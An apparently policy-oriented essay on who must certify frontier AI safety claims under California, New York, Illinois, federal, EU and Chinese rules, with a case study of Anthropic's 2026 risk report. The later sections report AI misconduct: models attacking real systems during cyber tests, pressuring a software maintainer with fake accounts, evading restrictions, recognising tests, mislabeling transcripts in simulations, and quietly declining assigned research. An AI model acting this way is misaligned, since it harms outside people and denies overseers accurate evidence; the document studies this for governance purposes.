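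The new wording was easier for a signer to certify truthfully. An executive can find out which tests the company ran and whether it followed up on the results, but not what a stranger will do with the model next year. The bill now listed factors for judging a developer's care, including the quality of its safety protocol and its investigation of risks.

A further amendment weakened enforcement by limiting developers' civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings reported that Anthropic had requested the limit on the attorney general's power to sue before harm was imminent, and called it the most significant amendment. Under the bill itself, a developer would have faced no civil penalty for a false statement of compliance that an engineer exposed before anyone was in danger. The amendments did add a civil penalty for outside auditors, but only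 if they *knowingly* made material misrepresentations in an audit report.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of Wiener's next bill, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face "clear and enforceable" consequences. But he wanted a framework based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

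### SB 53 and the good-faith exception

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

The law prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The prohibition does not mention knowledge or intent, but it exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

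The exception protects a developer only if its belief in the false statement was both sincere and reasonable, which makes the standard close to negligence. Suppose the company in the release example publishes the claim that its model attempted all 200 tasks. If the head of safety had asked every team for problems and the memo arrived a minute before publication, the exception would probably apply. If she had left hundreds of messages unread and asked nobody, the company would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

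The law does not specify whose good faith counts when a company makes a statement. The engineer knew that 90 tasks had ended early, but the head of safety did not. A court could look at either of them, the person who wrote the report or all of them together. A required signature would have helped by identifying one person whose beliefs and inquiries a court should examine first.

SB 53 does not require any officer to sign, and its penalties do not fall on individual executives. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must obey the ban on false statements about risk, but the law sets no civil penalty for them. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is modest for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving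 a model that cost $100 million in computing.

An employee who lies in one of these documents may still break another law. But it is unclear whether the federal false-statement statute applies, because developers publish the reports on their own websites or send them to a state office.

SB 53 makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant. Large developers must have a channel through which employees who work on serious safety risks can report dangers or violations anonymously. The company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. Employers may not retaliate against these employees for raising such concerns with the attorney general or with managers. The channel resembles those that chief executives certify under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but nobody at an AI developer has to certify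 that it works. Quarterly reporting could also be too slow to inform a release decision, since an engineer's warning might reach the directors two months after the model went on sale.

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law requires large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments. Illinois has since required audits, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also addresses audits.

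### New York moves toward California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) started with a higher knowledge standard. According to the National Law Review, the original text barred developers from knowingly making false statements or misleading omissions in the documents the Act required. A developer that made them through carelessness would not have violated that rule.

New York then replaced the Act's whole text before it took effect. The replacement moved the Act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Its new ban on false or misleading statements applies to every frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To the extent that the ban follows California's wording, it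 extends the Act's penalties from knowing falsehoods alone to unreasonable errors as well.

The Act imposes its duties and fines on developers and, like SB 53, appears to leave individuals out. Accounts of the fines differ. Morrison Foerster gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with the state, so no court has yet applied it to a false statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November 2026. A proposed successor, already under discussion that month, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's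 *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

### Six signatures at the White House

Senior AI executives did sign a safety document in 2026, but it carries no penalty. On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that the accord calls for:

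- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others.

The structure resembles financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the accord has no equivalent of the chief executive's certification. The six executives made promises about the future, much as investigators do on FDA's Form 1572. They did not state that their controls existed or worked, or that any particular model was safe.

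The accord also creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text does not rule out turning the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

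The signatures may still have some effect. If one of these companies turned out to have no outside evaluator, journalists and directors could point to the executive's signature, and the embarrassment might be worse than a $1 million fine. To use the accord in court against one of the six, an accuser would have to find a law that the broken promise violated, because the accord itself is not a law.

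## The auditor's signature in Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois requires a named person who works for an outside auditor to certify how well a large AI developer has followed the rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced later that month, would require a similar signature and a second, more demanding one. Neither measure requires an executive of the developer to certify anything about safety.

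### What the lead auditor certifies in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third-party auditor each year to check whether they have obeyed section 10 of the Act. That section requires developers, among other things, to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the audit tests compliance, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework.

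The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The report must include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

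The Act does not define those words, but they most naturally mean that the lead auditor vouches for the findings. The auditor does not have to certify that the report is complete, that the developer gave them enough access, or that any model is safe.

Suppose the developer's framework in the release example requires a complete cyberattack evaluation before every release. An auditor who read the logs would find the 90 interrupted tasks and report a deviation. An auditor who read only the head of safety's summary would report compliance and sign. A reader should then be able to find out that the auditor had not read the logs, but only by checking the report's section on methods.

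The Act sets no knowledge standard for the lead auditor. Its ban on false statements applies to developers, with the same good-faith exception as California's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, the developer also faces the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer can be penalized for violations such as failing to obtain an audit or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue. An auditor must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act contains no fine for an auditor who fails to meet these requirements.

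Other laws might apply to a dishonest or careless auditor. The engrossed text preserves duties and remedies under other law, so a developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, and an auditor who lied might have committed fraud. A federal false-statement charge would be harder to bring, because the report goes to the developer and then to state officials.

These rules give the developer and the lead auditor different stakes in what the audit finds. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general, who can fine the developer for the deviations it describes. The lead auditor risks nothing under the Act by missing them. This light treatment of auditors fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed,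 while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

### Two outside signatures in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the bill would require more outside review of bigger developers.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Outside review | Who signs |
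|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Lead auditor |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus an assessment at least every six months of whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Lead auditor and lead assessment partner |

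The FRONTIER Act uses the same wording as the Illinois law for the lead auditor's signature. Like that law, the bill sets no knowledge standard or penalty for the person who signs.

The second signature comes from an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department would license. Its lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, must certify that:

- the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information";
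- the organization was qualified to do the assessment;
- it is free from conflicts of interest; and
- the assessment followed the department's regulations.

The partner cannot add "to the best of my knowledge", the phrase that protects the official who signs a drug application. If an assessor copied a score wrongly and nobody noticed, the report would be inaccurate, so the certificate would be false. The organization may subcontract some of the work to specialists, but it stays responsible for the report and the certification, much as Jack Gillum stayed responsible for drawings that a steel fabricator had prepared.

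Much of the report will be opinion, because the organization has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Logs can't prove that judgment false, and if courts followed *Omnicare*, the partner would be vouching for the facts in the report and for the sincerity and basis of the opinion, but not for its correctness.

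The partner, or an equivalent official, must also sign a follow-up opinion. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the organization has seven more days to give its "professional judgment" on whether the fixes are adequate. That wording resembles the wording of California's rule for engineers who certify a fact.

### Three standards for one assessment

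The bill has no penalty specifically for a partner who signs a false certificate, and the fines in its part on verification apply to developers. However, because the report goes directly to a federal agency, a partner who knew it was false could be prosecuted under section 1001, the federal false-statement law. The certificate's unqualified wording makes it easier to show that it was false, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the partner knew this.

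The bill does set standards for the organization, and they differ from clause to clause.

The first is knowledge. A verification organization may not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report or opinion. The bill does not define "knowingly", so courts would have to decide whether it covers reckless disregard of the truth, as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition does. Willful blindness would presumably count. The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban, but it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license verification organizations and would have to revoke the license of any that fails to meet its obligations.

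Lawsuits after a catastrophe must meet a much higher standard. If a licensed organization assessed a model that later causes a catastrophe, the organization is immune from claims for the resulting losses under federal and state law. The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Willful misconduct is a higher standard than knowledge and a far higher one than recklessness. The bill borrows its definition from a federal law that shields the makers of vaccines and other products in public health emergencies. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

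Other clauses make the exception narrower. An organization that acted consistently with its obligations and the department's rules cannot have committed willful misconduct. Victims cannot demand its internal documents until it has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the judge has ruled on any request. They would therefore need evidence of its state of mind before they could read its emails. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the organization even if it had lied.

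The immunity provision covers "an IVO", the bill's abbreviation for a verification organization, but does not mention the people who work for it. Victims might sue the signing partner personally for negligence, and a court would then have to decide whether Congress meant to protect the partner too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the ban on misrepresentation but not the immunity.

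There is a practical case for some protection. Under the bill, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One such claim could bankrupt a small testing organization, so few might apply for a license. The duty to obtain an assessment starts no earlier than a year after the department first licenses an organization able to do the work, so if none qualified, no developer would ever have to be assessed. But a cap on damages or compulsory insurance could also have kept organizations in business, without protecting those that lied about a danger to property.

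Under the third standard, the Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license on finding that models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This requires no proof of knowledge or carelessness. The organization keeps its license only if it shows that it identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

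Suppose a verification organization assesses the developer in the release example. The 90 interrupted tasks hid how capable the model was, and its safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

| What the organization did | Ban on knowing misrepresentation | Lawsuit by an injured person | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and left it out of the report | Broken | Possible, if the person can prove willful misconduct | Lost |
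| Suspected nothing and never opened the logs | Not broken | Barred | Lost |
| Checked carefully but missed the fault | Not broken | Barred | Lost |
| Reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored | Not broken | Barred | Kept |

### Which standard makes the auditor look harder?

Only the license rule gives the organization a strong reason to open the logs. An organization that found nothing and suspected nothing is safe under the ban on knowing misrepresentation and the exception to immunity. Opening the logs creates a legal risk under those two rules, because an assessor who finds a fault can be punished for leaving it out. Under the license rule, an organization has a defense if it found a fault early and reported it, but not if it missed the fault.

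The rule treats an organization that checked carefully as harshly as one that never checked, so it raises the same objection as John Park's conviction over the rodents in his company's warehouse. Losing a license is less serious than a criminal record, but it could force an organization to close if its only business is assessing frontier models.

It may also discourage an organization from admitting its own mistakes. If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, the organization must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. Identifying the weakness in that report satisfies the first half of the license exception, but the organization must also show that the failure was not due to any deficiency in its own assessment. An organization that discovers in March that it overlooked the interrupted tasks in January might struggle to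 show this. It would then have a reason to put off reaching a firm conclusion, since the seven days do not begin until it reaches one. Congress could remove this problem by protecting organizations that promptly correct an honest error.

A cautious organization could also recommend dozens of corrections to cover whatever might go wrong later. Making them would take little effort, but the developer would have to sort the important ones from the rest. The bill discourages this to some extent, because the recommended corrections must have been adequate to fix the problem.

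Enforcement could be the largest difficulty. "Acceptable" mitigation is a judgment about benefits and risks, so unless there was a disaster, the Under Secretary and the organization could disagree about whether a model had failed. If only two or three organizations held licenses, revoking one's license could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. Because revocation is mandatory after an adverse finding, an official could be reluctant to make one. The rule also applies to the organization, so the partner who signed could move to another one.

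### Developers choose and pay their auditors

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer chooses its own outside reviewer. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The problem could be worse in AI than in accounting, because so few companies would meet the bill's definition of a very large developer. A verification organization with three clients might lose a third of its income if one of them left.

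Illinois prohibits developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from making any payment depend on the audit's results. The federal bill has the same rules for yearly compliance audits. Under these rules, a developer cannot pay an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor after a critical one.

The federal bill has stronger safeguards for verification organizations. Before licensing one, the Under Secretary would have to find that it has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that its proposed methods are adequate. The organization would have to report its sources of funding. It would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. The Government Accountability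 Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the organizations were independent.

The power to order a second assessment is probably the most useful of these, because a lenient organization would always know that someone else might repeat its work. But the bill does not require any repeat assessments, and an agency short of money or staff might order very few. A requirement to repeat a random sample of assessments every year would be a more credible threat.

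Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but said the text could still improve.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes an alternative in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It argues that no independent private market for AI assurance exists yet, so the government should check developers itself at first, then gradually hand the task to approved private organizations if a healthy market develops.

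A government assessor does not depend on a developer for its next contract, but it needs enough experts to do the work. The FAA had too few engineers to oversee Boeing closely and ended up delegating most of the 737 MAX plans. As an intermediate option, the Under Secretary could assign a licensed organization to each developer and pay the organization from a fee on the industry. This would extend a mechanism already in the bill, which charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registration.

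### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the draft's section on frontier oversight became a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

Progress then slowed. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved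 had reached the House floor. Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by early December.

OpenAI published a rival plan in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, bar states from adding their own, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors but sets no standard for what an auditor must know.

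If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, it would prevent states from enforcing their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit in 2028.

The federal bill prohibits false statements in a developer's reports on new models only if the developer makes them "knowingly". It also makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which is almost redundant because a developer can hardly state something in good faith while knowing it to be false. California can fine a large developer for an unreasonable error, but the federal bill would not punish the same error in such a report. The bill is stricter about a developer's response to a verification report, where a material misrepresentation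 can carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continues, even if the developer didn't know it was false.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its only criminal penalty is for people who willfully violate such an order or direct others to violate it, who could face 10 years in prison. An executive could therefore go to prison for keeping a model running after the government ordered a halt, without having signed any statement about whether the model was safe.

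### Who signs in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires a signature from the company instead of its auditor. Under Article 47, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must draw up and sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Under Annex V, the declaration must state the signer's name and function and the company they sign for. The Act does not specify how senior the signer must be, what they must check or what they must know. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by issuing the declaration. Any personal penalty for the signer depends on national law. The Act does not require a declaration for general-purpose models as such, including frontier models.

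Chinese guidance has named particular officers to sign safety assessments. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion, but do not specify who must sign it. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, required at least three people to sign the report if a provider assessed its own service: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of the part on legality. The assessment mainly covered training data and the service's output, including political content, and not catastrophic risk.

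The document set no penalty for a false signature. The interim measures refer instead to other laws, some of which punish individuals. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, regulators can fine managers directly responsible for a serious violation up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) and bar them from senior posts. These penalties depend on responsibility for the violation, so an officer could face them without having signed the assessment.

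## What a signer could know about an AI model, from Anthropic's 2026 risk report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its conclusion that misalignment in its Claude models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on reasoning that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer set for it. No law required an executive to certify the conclusion, but a sign-off law would require this kind of statement. If neither the signer nor a careful person in the same position could have discovered that such a statement was false, the signer would be liable only under strict liability. Anthropic and outside testers have published enough to work out what a signer could have known in this case.

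### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model for internal use, called Model 2. The section on misalignment deals with harm a model causes on purpose from inside an organization, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting a weakness in code or copying itself to outside computers.

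Anthropic considered known misalignment, hidden misalignment that would appear in many situations, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it broke the risk down as:

probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the company would fail to prevent

The main claims fill in this formula with phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so the result is also a phrase.

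Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing down their steps and at disguising what they were doing. If they cannot hide misbehavior, finding little of it in tests and daily use is good evidence that they rarely misbehave. Anthropic accepted that if the claim about covert capabilities were wrong, many of its other claims would fail. It also relied on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, and on automated monitoring of how its staff use Claude.

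Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The August 2026 report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi knew of no strict boundary between "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to choose "medium". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "low" was false, because informed readers can choose different words for the same evidence.

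### Who approved the report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, company experts draft each risk report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

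The policy does not prescribe wording for the two executives' approval or require them to describe what they checked. By approving, they decide what the company will do, whereas in a certification they would be assuring outsiders that something is true. An executive could honestly approve a report as adequate for an internal decision while doubting some of its claims.

Anthropic also had Claude review the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude finished in 24 minutes and acknowledged its own conflict of interest in the review.

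Other developers assign the decision differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a group of internal safety leaders recommend which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release it, and a board committee can reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A sign-off law could therefore name the person who already decides at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would have to pick someone at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed their arrangements since 2025, since these policies can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

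Some important decisions come before release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal evaluations found significant progress in cybersecurity. Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them, but that review is much shorter and consists mainly of discussions among key people. Most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. A law that required a signature only at public release would not have applied to Model 2, even though Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model.

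### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

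METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The executives who approved the report could read the same examples. If an executive had publicly certified that the monitoring was strong, a prosecutor could have used the internal version as evidence of what that executive knew. Under *Omnicare*, leaving out those examples could have made even a sincere opinion misleading.

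METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". The review relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

A judgment that relies on a model's limited capabilities can quickly go out of date. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to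 measure. A certificate that relies on a model's limits should therefore state the date and the exact model it covers.

METR's review also distinguishes between a conclusion being correct and being well supported. In May, METR (2026) had found that the part of the February risk report on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. A signer who reaches a correct conclusion without adequate support has certified nothing false, but has given readers less assurance than they would expect from a signature. Missouri's licensing board disciplined Daniel Duncan partly for giving a baseless assurance about the Hyatt's walkways.

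### What the tests missed

The report's coverage ended on July 15. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, Anthropic started checking the transcripts of its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI made a similar disclosure, and found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

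Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to establish even this. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no other case as serious. An executive who certified in mid-July that these tests ran without internet access would have been wrong, and the company's own systems had not flagged the problem.

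Mythos 5's behavior in one incident also shows why tests are hard to interpret. The model correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, in which a model recognizes a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic listed this second problem among the limitations of its report, acknowledging that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

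Another test raised both problems. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

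AISI replayed the scenario for its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, but when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. An evaluation based on questions about ethics would therefore have predicted its behavior poorly. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could reflect better values, better recognition of tests, or both.

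The problem also occurred outside cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Faults in training can weaken the evidence too. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out before they act. If training rewards a model for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning. According to passages of the risk report quoted by thezvi, the system scoring Mythos 5 could see the model's reasoning in about 2.7 percent of training episodes. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such faults, but then kept finding more.

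### When AI does the evaluating

Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude to search them. The signer therefore depends on the accuracy and honesty of the kind of system under review. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that models in simulations sometimes mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next, and sometimes secretly changed code. These simulations don't show that Claude mislabeled anything in the real search.

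Anthropic did find a milder problem in its own research. In one experiment, staff asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude worked on existing methods but declined to invent new ones, and staff found out only three days later, when someone read its notes. The refusal may have been defensible, but a signer who assumed Claude had completed the work would have been wrong.

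The *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence. A signer could follow a simpler version of this advice now by having people recheck a random sample of what the AI had cleared. The sample would reveal common errors but could easily miss rare but important ones.

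### What an honest signer could have certified

Suppose a law had required Anthropic's chief executive to sign some statements on the day the risk report appeared.

| Statement | Kind | Could the chief executive honestly have signed it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The results in this report match our evaluation records." | Fact | Yes, after staff had compared them |
| "Our cybersecurity tests never gave a model unintended internet access." | Fact | No, the company had disclosed otherwise on July 30 |
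| "Our biological weapons filters covered all contractor traffic." | Fact | No, the report itself disclosed a gap |
| "We drafted, reviewed and approved this report as our policy requires." | Compliance | Probably, since each step leaves a record |
| "No model has crossed our threshold for automated AI research." | Compliance, resting on a judgment | Yes, if sincere, but METR thought a crossing plausible |
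| "The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low." | Judgment | Yes, as an opinion that disclosed its basis and the main doubts |

The statement about filters could have been checked, but no one checked it. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters, because the traffic was labeled for internal use. An executive could have sincerely certified complete coverage during that time. A test message sent through the contractors' system would probably have revealed the gap, so failing to send one could have been grounds for finding the executive negligent.

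A signer can more easily certify that Anthropic followed its procedures. For example, the policy allows at most 30 days between the date a report covers and its publication, and Anthropic published this one on the thirtieth day.

A signer can't check the threshold for automated research without relying on an estimate. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's improvements in computing power and efficiency multiply effective scale by 9, so a year at double pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the increase AI caused.

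METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk in this area too, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. The policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold, but only if Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed it. Anthropic could therefore be wrong about the model and still follow its policy, and an executive who certified compliance would be telling the truth.

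Anthropic had also changed the wording of the threshold since its previous report. A certificate of compliance would need to state which version of the rules it referred to. Otherwise a developer could make a doubtful statement true by rewriting the rule before anyone signed.

### Staff warnings and what executives knew

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

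These doubts concern later models, so they are not evidence that the July rating was wrong. They would matter if an executive now certified one of the unreleased models as safe. The article alone would be weak proof of what that executive knew, because it reports staff concern in general and does not show who received which warning, so prosecutors would look for emails, meeting notes and test results. But after the article, neither chief executive could plausibly claim not to know that staff had serious doubts.

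An executive can know about doubts without knowing that a statement is false. An executive who listened to the critics, examined the tests and sided with the employees who thought the problems were fixable would not be lying by certifying a sincere judgment that the fixes had worked. Signing after hearing the warnings, without finding out whether anyone had dealt with them, would be much closer to recklessness. Under *Omnicare*, widespread dissent would also matter more than one junior employee's disagreement, since a reader would probably want to know that many of the people who had tested the model thought it unsafe.

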